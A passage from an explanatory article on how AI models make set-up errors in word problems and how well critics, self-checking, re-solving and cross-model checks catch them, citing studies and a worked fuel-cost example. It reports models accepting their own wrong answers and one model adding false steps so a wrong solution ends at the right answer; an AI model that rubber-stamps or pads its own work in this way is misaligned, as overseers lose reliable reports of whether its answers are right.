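People usually make this error after a number has lost its unit, as happened with the fueller's 1.77 on Flight 143. The next person then supplies whichever unit seems natural. A solver working alone can also make the error, by jotting down "150" and "8" without units and returning to them a minute later. The risk is greatest where people use two systems of units side by side, as with distances in Britain and many blood tests.

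Wang and colleagues give the example of creatinine, a waste product in the blood that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some laboratories report it in micromoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre. Since 134 micromoles per litre is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, a solver who puts 134 into a formula written for milligrams per decilitre enters a value almost 90 times too large. An error of that size often shows up in the result, but miles and kilometres are close enough that confusing them can go unnoticed.

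In the 940 medical cases, the judge recorded 204 unit conversion errors by Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than the number of errors involving wrong or missing values. When the model wrote a program to do the calculation, the number of unit conversion errors fell only to 181. A program converts a unit only if the model includes the conversion in the code. Giving the model the right formula reduced the number more, to 107, perhaps because the formula specifies the units for its inputs.

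The specialists who wrote the benchmark also made unit errors. One calculator corrects the QT interval, a measurement from an electrocardiogram, for the patient's heart rate. The instructions told models to answer in seconds, but the answer key was in milliseconds, so a correct answer differed from the key by a factor of a thousand. Wang and colleagues had to discard every case for that calculator. They also discarded every case that asked for a baby's due date, because somebody had mistyped the formula in the spreadsheet that produced the answers. The spreadsheet calculated correctly from the wrong formula, so the key was wrong for all of these cases.

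### Misapplied formula

A formula is a general rule that the solver brings to the problem, such as fuel used equals distance times consumption. The solver can choose a formula that doesn't fit the case or misremember the right one. Careful rereading can correct a mistaken relation, because the relation is in the text. But the van problem doesn't include the rule for turning a distance and a consumption figure into litres, so a solver with the wrong rule in mind can reread the text many times without finding anything to contradict it.

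Suppose the solver divides the distance by 8, as if the van did 8 kilometres to the litre:

`150 * 1.609344 / 8 * 1.75 * 1.50`

The computer returns 79.2099. Division would be the right method for a figure in kilometres per litre or miles per gallon, the kind drivers in Britain and the United States are used to. But a van that uses 8 litres per 100 km travels 12.5 kilometres on a litre, not 8, so the solver's figure for fuel use is about 56% too high. This could also be called a unit error, since the solver has misread the unit of the 8. It seems more useful to class it as a formula error, because the solver divides instead of multiplying and no conversion factor is missing.

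One of the medical cases shows how such an error can pass a check of the final answer. High blood sugar lowers the measured sodium concentration, so doctors use a formula to correct for it. The patient's sodium was 127 and his glucose was 527. The required formula gives 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.248. A model instead calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432, using the wrong coefficient and not subtracting 100. The judge marked the formula as wrong but the values and arithmetic as correct. The original benchmark accepted the answer because it allowed an error of 5% either way.

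GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 62.7% under the original rules and 43.6% when Wang and colleagues required every stage to be right. The new grading also had a much stricter tolerance for the final number, so the 19-point drop cannot be read as the share of cases with concealed set-up errors.

Wrong formulas were the most common error the judge found in Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The table shows how the counts changed when Wang and colleagues gave the model different kinds of help. The categories overlap, so the counts in a row do not add up to the number of wrong answers.

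| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B (940 cases) | Formula | Wrong value | Missing value | Unit conversion | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond written reasoning | 757 | 301 | 308 | 204 | 426 |
| Review of its own answer, up to five rounds | 818 | 370 | 716 | 46 | 101 |
| Code to do the calculation | 776 | 416 | 430 | 181 | 91 |
| Formula looked up in a library | 211 | 213 | 142 | 107 | 318 |
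| Formula looked up, and code | 170 | 237 | 131 | 83 | 74 |

Running code removed almost four fifths of the arithmetic errors, but formula errors rose slightly. The model also took more wrong values from the notes when it had to write a program, perhaps because doing both at once is hard for a small model. Looking up the formula removed more than 70% of the formula errors but only a quarter of the arithmetic errors. A single worked example from the same calculator had a similar effect, reducing formula errors to 295 while arithmetic errors stayed above 400.

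The results for self-review are the most relevant to AI critics. The model reread and revised its answer until it could find no more errors, up to five times. Arithmetic errors fell by about three quarters and unit errors by even more, so the review did find some faults in the set-up. But formula errors rose from 757 to 818, and a model that does not know the right formula has no obvious way to find it by rereading its answer. Missing values more than doubled. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 8.3% to 6.8% on questions with an equation and from 6.8% to 5.9% on questions that add up points for a patient's symptoms.

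The exact mix of errors is uncertain, since the judge's agreement with the experts on which kinds of error an answer contained ranged from 73% to 90%. Wang and colleagues also compared three judge models on answers produced with the formula looked up but without code. The share of failed answers in which arithmetic was classified as the first error was 32% with DeepSeek-R1 as judge, 17% with GPT-4o-mini and 7% with GPT-4.1. With code, the share fell to between 1% and 3% under all three judges. The effect of code is therefore well supported, but a single judge's figure is not a reliable measure of how common arithmetic errors are.

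### Where AI models still make set-up errors

Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, so counts of its errors are a poor guide to how often a current model would choose the wrong formula. The same is true of the counts researchers made in 2024 from English school word problems, and both sets are now mainly useful as history. Current models solve nearly all of those school problems, which leaves too few wrong answers to sort into kinds.

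The more recent Arabic study puts school problems into forms of the language that models see less often. Each problem has a plain translation and a localized version with local names, places, currencies and numerals. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the eleven models, averaged 89.1% on the translations and 89.7% on the localized versions. Its scores ranged from 84.4% in Moroccan Arabic to 94.8% in Jordanian. The weakest model, Atlas-Chat-2B, averaged 25.1% and 19.9%. Abo Mokh and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of GPT-5.4 and the other newer models, so these models would probably do better in normal use.

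Abo Mokh and colleagues also read wrong answers in Jordanian and Emirati Arabic and sorted them by cause. The most common errors were in reasoning or set-up, especially misread percentages, proportions and comparisons such as "double". They did not publish counts or say how the errors divided between strong and weak models, so most may have come from the weaker ones. Some of the answers were based on a different but consistent reading of an ambiguous problem, and these are arguably not errors.

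Execution errors also occurred. One answer in Jordanian Arabic correctly found 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds in a treasure chest, but gave their total as 695 instead of 595. Another concerned a pair of boots that cost 5 dinars more than two pairs of heels at 33 and 66 dinars. The model wrote a correct equation, but dropped the 5 in the next line and answered 99 instead of 104. This is also an execution error because the equation included the 5.

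Localization also affected which problems a model solved. Abo Mokh and colleagues compared 3,582 pairs of translated and localized problems across three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model. In 8.8% of the pairs, the model got one version right and the other wrong, although the mathematics was the same. The average score fell by only 1.2 percentage points because many changes from right to wrong were offset by changes from wrong to right. Even the largest model got only one version right in 5.6% of its pairs. Some of this is chance, since a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question differently each time. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and dialect, however, localization changed the outcome more often than sampling a new answer to the same question did. The pairs do not show whether the set-up or the execution changed, but a model that sets up a problem purely from its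 mathematical content should not be affected by whether a customer is called Mary or Fatema.

Set-up errors are now most likely where the text is harder to interpret than a school exercise or where the solver needs a rule that the text does not supply. The medical cases involve both difficulties, and GPT-4o got only 64% of the equation-based questions fully right even with the formula looked up and code to do the arithmetic. *From Abstract to Contextual* supports this, since it traced most failures on story problems to formulation. The same difficulty arises when language models write optimization models, in which a program searches for the cheapest or best plan under a set of constraints, and there are many more relations to get right.

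## Recomputation by a critic or by code

A step-level critic receives both the problem and the written solution, so it has everything it needs to find a set-up error. Whether it does so depends on how much of the solution it accepts before it starts to check. Suppose a solver uses the van's 150 miles as 150 kilometres and writes:

1. At 8 litres per 100 km, the van uses 0.08 litres per km.
2. The outward leg takes 150 × 0.08 = 12 litres.
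3. The return leg takes 25% less, which is 12 × 0.75 = 9 litres.
4. The trip takes 12 + 9 = 21 litres and costs 21 × £1.50 = £31.50.

The only mistake is in step 2, where the 150 should be 241.4. It is easy to miss because the 150 has no unit and appears in the problem.

### Three depths of checking

The shallowest check redoes the arithmetic in each step. The critic multiplies 150 by 0.08 and gets 12, takes three quarters of 12 and gets 9, and continues to £31.50. It takes every number and operation from the solution, so it finds nothing wrong.

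A critic that can run programs may translate the solution into code instead:

`150*0.08*1.75*1.5`

The computer returns 31.5, and the critic writes "correct". But the critic only rearranged the solver's set-up and put the 150 into the program unchanged, so the result doesn't independently confirm the answer. The check looks independent because the solver never wrote the critic's line or the factor 1.75, which combines the two legs.

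The most thorough check is to reread the problem before judging each step. At step 2 the critic then sees that the distance is in miles but the consumption is per kilometre, and rejects the step. Even this check can fail if the critic only confirms that the number 150 appears in the text, without checking what it measures and in which unit. If the critic writes a program after noticing the mismatch, the program will include the factor 1.609344 and return £50.69.

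Some instructions that keep a critic to its task also discourage it from the deepest check, which is to work out its own set-up. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) told the critic in *Discover and Prove* to act as a "verifier, NOT a solver" and to report any error that breaks the logical chain. Their two examples of factual and logical errors were a sum such as 2 + 3 = 6 and an invalid rule for subtracting inequalities. A misread distance does not break that chain. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also told some of the critics they compared in *GenPRM* not to solve the problem.

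### Judging the steps one at a time

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, count a solution's reasoning as correct if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Step 3 of the van solution follows from step 2, since 25% less than 12 litres is 9 litres, and step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3. Only step 2 conflicts with the problem, so a critic that accepts it will find no reason to reject the later steps.

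Let *V*(*i*) be 1 if the critic accepts step *i* and 0 if it rejects it. The critic accepts the whole solution only if the product *V*(1) × *V*(2) × … × *V*(*n*) is 1. If a critic wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it would reject about 40% of correct ten-step solutions. However, if a solution contains one misread quantity, extra steps that follow from the misreading give the critic no extra reason to reject it.

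An arithmetic slip also affects just one step, but a critic can detect it from that step alone, as with 12 × 0.75 = 8. The arithmetic in 150 × 0.08 = 12 is correct, so the critic has to compare the step with a sentence in the problem to see that it is set up wrongly.

Checking step by step does improve critics in general. Guo and colleagues built a critic that judges each step in a separate run, with the problem and the rest of the solution as context. They tested it on solutions to 204 competition problems. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, the score for identifying flawed solutions rose from 75.9 to 83.4. (The score, F1, combines the share of flawed solutions found with the share of alarms that were justified.)

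The experts who marked these solutions sorted the flaws into guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and logical fallacies. The critic looked for all of these except calculation errors, which Guo and colleagues left to tools. Misreading the problem was not one of the types, so we can infer little about set-up errors from the improvement.

### Writing code for every step

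Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM, a critic, to combine reasoning in words with code. For each step, it writes an analysis and then a Python program. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the critic then gives its verdict. The step's score is the probability that the critic assigns to "yes", given the problem, the solution so far, and its own earlier analyses and outputs. If the critic accepted 150 × 0.08 at step 2, its input for judging step 3 includes that approval.

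The critic's training labels did usually mark set-up errors as wrong. Zhao and colleagues had a model continue each partial solution many times and counted how often it reached the known right answer. They labelled a step as wrong if it reduced this success rate to less than 80% of its previous value. A step that treated miles as kilometres would usually get this label, because few continuations would reach £50.69. In use, however, the critic has no right answer to compare with and must recognise the misreading from the text.

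One of their examples shows what running the code can add. In simplifying cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°, a solution replaced cos 86° with sin 2°. The correct replacement is sin 4°, since 86° is 90° − 4°. In its written analysis, the critic accepted the step and even stated that 86° is 90° − 2°, but the code's output corrected the error. Code can check this step because it contains both sides of the claimed equality.

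Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed, using the four sets of problems in ProcessBench. The score combines how often a critic finds the first error in a wrong solution with how often it clears a right one. These results are for the version of GenPRM with 7 billion parameters, a small model:

| What the critic used | School word problems | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|
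| Written analysis only | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Analysis, and code that nobody ran | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Analysis, code and its output | 81.0 | 80.5 |

A version trained to write only code and given the code's output averaged 69.6, so most of the critic's ability came from the analysis in words. On the school problems, running the code made no difference to the score, though writing it seemed to help slightly.

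The full critic found the first error in 69.6% of the wrong solutions to school problems and in 80.5% of the wrong solutions to harder problems from a collection called MATH. The school problems involve easier mathematics, but more of their difficulty lies in the wording, so the critic may have scored lower on them because it missed set-up errors. It may also have scored higher on MATH because all of GenPRM's training problems came from that collection.

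### Questions about tables

Code made a bigger difference in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, where Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) trained critics of the same design to check answers to questions about tables. They labelled 1,916 steps by hand to test the critics. Adding code raised the share of correct verdicts by between 3 and 10 percentage points across four datasets and two model sizes.

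Tang and colleagues also randomly sampled 60 steps on which the critic with code and the critic without it disagreed. The critic with code was right on 43 of them. It did well at counting, adding up, checking thresholds and looking up particular cells in the table.

The lookups probably help explain why code was more useful here than in mathematics. A program that reads a cell from the table uses the original data, so it can catch a number that the solver misread. The van program took its 150 from the solution. To make the same check, it would have to take the distance and its unit from the problem text, and a word problem rarely gives its data in a form that a program can read directly.

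Among the other 17 steps, Tang and colleagues found two common faults. Some programs retrieved much or all of the table when the claim depended on only a few cells, leaving the critic to find the relevant ones in a long output. In other cases, the critic confused row numbers that counted the header with those that didn't, and read the wrong row. Choosing which cells to read is part of the critic's own set-up, and a computer will read the wrong row if given the wrong row number, so code can introduce set-up errors into a check.

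The sample contains only cases where the two critics disagreed, so 43 out of 60 is also not an overall success rate. The sample leaves out every wrong step that both critics passed, including any where both accepted the same misreading.

A critic can also find the wrong step and still give the solution a good score. Tang and colleagues ranked solutions by their average step score and found that a higher average did not reliably mean a more accurate answer. One reason was that many correct but irrelevant steps could raise the average. If a critic scored step 2 of the van solution 0 and each of the other three steps 1, the solution would still average 0.75.

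### Errors left after self-checking

Liu and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on which errors a model removes when it checks its own work. Their system first looks in ordinary language for an answer to a competition problem, then tries to prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, does the first part by writing a solution, checking it step by step for faults and revising it, for up to 30 rounds.

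They sorted the wrong answers by hand for two sets of problems that ask for an answer. One set has 70 problems from FIMO, a collection of problems considered for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the other has 45 from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The table gives the number of problems with each main type of error, before and after the model checked its own work.

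| Main type of error | FIMO (70 problems) | CombiBench (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor arithmetic or computational error | 9 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Failed to understand the problem | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Ignored or misused a constraint | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Faulty basis for the reasoning | 2 → 2 | 5 → 3 |
| Reasoning not deep enough | 4 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

Self-checking removed more than half of the arithmetic errors but none of the three misunderstandings of the problem. In one of those three, from the 2010 Olympiad, the model invented an operation that the problem does not contain. A critic that checks the steps against one another can find each use of such an operation consistent with the rest.

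If comprehension errors and misused constraints both count as set-up errors, self-checking reduced set-up errors from eight to seven. These numbers are small, and even if self-checking removed comprehension errors at the same rate as arithmetic errors, there would be about a 9% chance that all three comprehension errors survived. The arithmetic and comprehension errors also came from different sets of problems, so the difference in how often self-checking removed them may partly reflect the kind of mathematics.

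Self-checking raised the number of right answers from 38 to 43 on FIMO and from 29 to 32 on CombiBench. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds added no right answers on either set, and only one on 340 problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

### Critics' results by type of error

Other researchers have planted errors of known types in correct solutions and tested whether critics found them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o insert errors into solutions in which every step was labelled by purpose, such as restating the problem, splitting it into parts, gathering facts or deducing a result. This produced 2,995 faulty solutions. Nearly all critics were worse at finding errors in restating, splitting and gathering than in deduction. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the best overall score, averaged about 65 for restatements and 79 for deductions,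 on a scale where random guessing scores 50.

This fits the idea that critics are weaker on the set-up, but part of the gap comes from planted redundant steps, which critics found hard to spot and which need not change the answer. On steps that gathered wrong information, o3-mini scored 77, almost as high as on deductions. Redundancy doesn't explain the low score for restatements, because none of the errors planted there were redundant steps.

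The general-purpose models in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* were also biased towards judging steps correct. For example, o3-mini judged 82.6% of right steps correctly but only 69.0% of wrong ones, and for GPT-4o the figures were 83.0% and 57.5%. When o3-mini did report an error, it tended to place it too late in the solution.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, tested for two errors that closely match missing quantities and misapplied formulas. Open models trained to score steps averaged 54.4 when a necessary condition was missing and 56.3 when a step applied a theory where it does not hold. They averaged 61.5 on statements that contradicted known facts. People scored above 81 on all three. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored 73.5 on misapplied theories but 63.3 on missing conditions. Better models may recognise a misapplied rule more readily than an omission, though this evidence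 comes from one model tested on a small part of the benchmark.

Seeing a correct solution only modestly improves a model's ability to find the first error in a wrong one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions. On 1,002 solutions to school problems, GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time without a correct solution and 63.6% of the time with one. On harder problems, the figures were 39.3% and 43.7%. These figures measure how well a critic can locate the error, not how often it would accept a wrong answer, since a critic with the correct solution could reject a wrong answer just by comparing the last lines.

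When an error came from misunderstanding the question, the models placed it much later than it occurred. They did not do this with calculation and unit conversion errors. This is probably because the first step after a misunderstanding looks reasonable, and the error becomes noticeable only when a later number looks odd. Such a critic might correctly reject £31.50 but wrongly blame step 4.

Part of the difficulty comes from matching two solutions that use different methods. In *Ask-Before-Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in unusual solutions to 200 school problems and asked models to locate and classify them. GPT-4o was right 43.4% of the time without a reference solution and 53.3% with one that used the conventional method. It was right 73.8% of the time when the reference followed the same method as the solution under review, which let the model compare the two line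 by line.

### How often rereading the problem helps

A good critic rereads the problem, so it may not simply adopt the solution's set-up. The best evidence for this comes from a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who had GPT-4 plant a single error in each of 1,800 correct solutions to mathematics problems and then tested how often models detected the error. GPT-4 detected 98.6% of the misread values, 98.8% of the unit errors and 99.5% of the misapplied formulas, but only 68.1% of the calculation errors.

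A critic that only repeated the arithmetic would have shown the opposite pattern. GPT-4 had no calculator in this test and was evidently better at comparing a solution with the text than at multiplying. The rates are probably too favourable, because every solution in the collection was faulty and a critic that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Weaker models also did much worse, and the average detection rate for unit errors across all six models was 53.5%.

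Some checks have also succeeded on harder problems. In an example from *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that criticises its own steps as it writes them catches a misread condition in a counting problem about a Greek army. When Llama 3.1 8B reviewed its own medical calculations, it removed most of its unit errors but not its formula errors.

GPT-4 had near-perfect rates while GPT-OSS-120B removed one set-up error in eight, probably more because the errors came from different sources than because the models differ. GPT-4 was checking for errors planted in correct solutions to fairly easy problems, which it would usually have read correctly itself. GPT-OSS-120B was checking for its own misreadings of hard problems, and a model that misreads a sentence once is likely to misread it again. Rereading helps when the critic interprets the problem differently from the solver. Everyday use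 is closer to the GPT-OSS-120B case, since the same model, or a close relative, often writes and checks the work.

Even a critic that can read the problem correctly may accept a wrong solution it is shown. Srivatsa and colleagues asked models to correct a wrong solution with the right one available. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained for mathematics, often left the first wrong step unchanged and added more false steps to make the last line match the right answer. In one example, it got the same step right when it solved the problem by itself. Across the models, success at solving a problem was only weakly related to success at finding the error in a given solution. A critic that could work out £50.69 for the van may therefore still approve £31.50 when it sees the four steps. This is a reason to hide the candidate answer from it.

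## Solving the problem again from scratch

Re-solving means working a problem again from its text, without seeing the candidate answer, and comparing the two results. Unlike recomputation, it makes the second solver work out a new set-up. Suppose the first solver treated the miles as kilometres and got £31.50 for the van. If the second solver converts the miles, they get £50.69, and the disagreement is a reason to look for a mistake. If they also overlook the miles, they get £31.50 again, and the wrong answer seems confirmed. Re-solving is therefore less useful the more often the second solver repeats the first one's mistake.

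### What can differ between a solution and its check

A solution and its check are independent if an error in the solution does not make the same error in the check any more likely. People try to get closer to independence by changing one or more of four things.

| What differs | On the van problem | A mistake both can still make |
|---|---|---|
| The checker does not see the candidate answer | The same model starts again from the text | Using the miles as kilometres a second time |
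| The method | Convert the consumption to litres per mile and leave the distance in miles | Reading "25% less" as "25% of" |
| The solver | A model from another company does the work | Any misreading that the wording invites |
| The source of facts | Look up how to get fuel from litres per 100 km | Taking the 150 miles as the whole trip |

A check can be independent for one mistake and not for another. The second measurement on Flight 143, for example, could have exposed an error in the first tank reading but not the wrong conversion factor.

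A new source of facts can help even when the solver stays the same, as it did when Wang and colleagues let a small model look up medical formulas.

### How far agreement should raise confidence

Let *p* be the share of candidate answers that are right, *a* the chance that a second solver reproduces a right answer, and *c* the chance that it repeats the same wrong one. (The letter *a* no longer stands for the candidate answer.) Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer is right when the two solvers agree on it:

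*P*(right | agree) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

Suppose 70 of 100 candidate answers are right, and the second solver reproduces a right answer with probability *a* = 0.9, so it agrees with 63 of them. If it repeats a wrong answer with probability *c* = 0.1, it also agrees with 3 of the 30 wrong ones, and 95% of the agreed answers (63 of 66) are right. If *c* is 0.79, it agrees with about 24 of the wrong ones, and only 73% of the agreed answers are right.

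| *c* | Agreements per 100 problems | Candidate right if the solvers agree | Candidate right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 95% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 75 | 84% | 28% |
| 0.79 | 87 | 73% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 70% | 70% |

When *c* equals *a*, as in the last row, the comparison gives no information. A high *c* also makes disagreements harder to use. When *c* is 0.79, the candidate answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong after a disagreement, so replacing it with the second answer would lose more correct answers than it gained.

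Recomputation fits the same formula. In the earlier example of 100 solutions, it reproduced every right answer and two thirds of the wrong ones, so *a* = 1 and *c* = 2/3, and the formula again gives 78%. Re-solving usually has a lower *a*, because the second solver sometimes fails on a problem the first got right. Agreement between the two solvers is stronger evidence of a right answer than agreement under recomputation only if *c* falls by a larger proportion than *a*.

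A second solver repeats a wrong answer only if it also makes an error and that error leads to the same number. Two arithmetic slips seldom do. Different set-up errors usually lead to different numbers too, as the four wrong costs for the van show. So if two solvers agree on a wrong price, they have probably made the same set-up error.

Re-solving a problem many times may add little. Suppose *c* is 0.79 and ten new solutions all agree with the candidate. If each new solution independently has a 79% chance of repeating a wrong answer and a 90% chance of repeating a right one, the ten agreements raise confidence from 70% to 90%. But if the model always repeats the same 79% of its wrong answers and the same 90% of its right ones, the first agreement raises confidence to 73% and the other nine add nothing. A sentence that the model consistently misreads is closer to the second case.

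### When the same model answers again

The value of 0.79 comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open vision-language models on questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five datasets and then, in a fresh context, judged whether its own answers were right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues then had the models answer again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was wrong, the new one was identical to or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of the new answers repeated or stayed compatible with the original error, 16.0% were wrong in another way or unresolved, and 8.3% were right. "Compatible" is a looser standard than giving the same number, so these rates probably overestimate *c*.

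The models were also especially likely to accept their own errors. Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it who had written them, and collected 122,364 judgments. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are to all the models, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the lower ratio and about 90% at the higher.

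Part of this is a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. In another test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but for three of the six models the difference was close to zero or negative.

### Testing the point on which two answers differ

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the second answer to find a better question. It applies to answers that the model has already accepted, and it has three stages, each in a fresh context:

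1. Contrast. The model answers the original question again without seeing the candidate, which produces a rival answer. Then, without the image, it turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about what the image shows.
2. Measure. The model sees the image and the new question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. Bind. The model receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports.

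The acceptance stands only if the model picks the candidate. The rival doesn't count as a vote, since it may be wrong as well.

The table compares this remedy with three simpler checks, with results averaged over the six models and five datasets. In self-grounded verification, the model writes down what it sees before it learns the candidate answer. The last column uses the agreement formula, with acceptance in place of agreement, and assumes that 70% of the candidate answers were right.

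| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Right among accepted, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the answer is right | 72.9% | 84.0% | 73% |
| Answer again without seeing the candidate, then compare | 89.6% | 94.8% | 71% |
| Self-grounded verification | 58.9% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Contrast, measure, bind | 39.5% | 62.0% | 79% |

Simple re-solving was the least useful because it accepted almost every answer. It accepted more wrong answers than the 79.0% figure would suggest, perhaps because the comparison counted loosely similar answers as the same. The new method accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 38% of the right ones. The size of its lead over self-grounded verification on wrong answers is uncertain, because the table puts it at 19.4 percentage points and the paper's abstract at 14.6.

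The method also did better when a model used the verdicts to revise its answers over five rounds. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking but ended at 41.3% with the new method, so the better verdicts prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy.

A smaller experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests why the choice of question matters. Five of the models checked claims such as that a region lay in the left half of an image. Without help, they gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. The rate was 57% when the prompt included the region's true horizontal position, which settles the claim, and 44% when it included the true vertical position, which is irrelevant to left and right.

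The procedure would be easy to adapt to the van problem, where the candidate is £31.50 and the rival is £50.69. The two solutions differ over the distance, so the neutral question could be "In what unit does the problem give the distance to the depot?" A fresh reader would answer "miles", which supports £50.69. However, if both solutions used kilometres, there would be no difference to ask about. If they differed over whether to multiply or divide by 8, a reader might not be able to tell from the text alone which is right, because the problem never states the formula.

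The 79% rate probably doesn't carry over to the word "miles" in a short text, which is much easier to see than details in a medical image. Small models have trouble reading medical images, and in a comparison on samples they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often with those than with everyday images. But a model can probably still miss the same thing twice in a text without any influence from its first answer.

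### Checking by a model of the same family or another

A critic that sees the solution may still work better if it is a different model from the one that wrote it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how well 37 open models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family (such as other sizes of Llama 3) and answers from other families. They used nine sets of problems, including school word problems. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of right answers among those the checker accepts minus the share before the check, or *P*(right | accepted) − *p* in the notation above.

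The gain was largest when solver and checker came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself. Strong solvers were more likely than weak ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more two models' written solutions resembled each other, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker accepted.

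The strongest model families may gain little from self-checking partly because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions of fact, where a checker needs nearly the same knowledge as the solver. So another model should catch a wrong relation in a word problem more easily than an error in a formula that neither model knows.

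Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Variation in Verification* that even a critic that sees the solution often works out its own answer for comparison. On harder problems, the critics' own answers were more often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. In one set of hard problems, 39.1% of these false rejections involved a mistake in the critic's own working. In the formula, false rejections correspond to a fall in *a*.

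Better solvers also made errors that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. According to Zhou and colleagues, weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake, such as a missed case. A calculation that is set up wrongly but then computed correctly follows the same pattern.

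This makes self-checking results harder to interpret, including those in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent competition problems. The three models then marked the same steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in either of the other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini may have a blind spot for its own mistakes, or its errors may simply have been harder to see. The odds ratios for the medical images are stronger evidence of a blind spot because that analysis allowed for how hard the errors were to see.

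Pandit and colleagues also found some reason for optimism, because on most problems each of the three models was more accurate at judging its steps than at writing them. Claude Sonnet 4 was still a poor checker, since it marked nearly every step as correct.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so a model from another company is not necessarily an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

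When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. The same was true of more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. More accurate models are wrong less often, though, which lowers *c*.

Kim and colleagues also marked each model's answers using another model's answers as the key, which is a form of re-solving. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the marking model, because errors they shared with it counted as right answers. The inflation was greatest for models from the same company as the marking model.

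The 60% and 42% are rates among cases in which both models are wrong. Multiplying either by the chance that the second model fails on a problem the first got wrong would give *c*. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a single measure that takes both factors into account, for use on difficult science questions.

More recent figures suggest that the problem remains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Someone without the answer key would not know which model to trust over the majority.

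*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of future events. The errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had an average correlation of 0.77. The errors of human forecasters typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the closest of these studies to the van problem, gave five models 500 everyday calculations. The correlation between two models' patterns of answers ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. Some pairs are therefore more independent than others, but the correlation doesn't show how often two models gave the same wrong number. When the answer is a price or a distance, that could happen much less often than in multiple choice, where every model sees the same tempting wrong option.

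### Programs written separately from one specification

Software engineers tested the value of separate solutions long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating with one another, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have.

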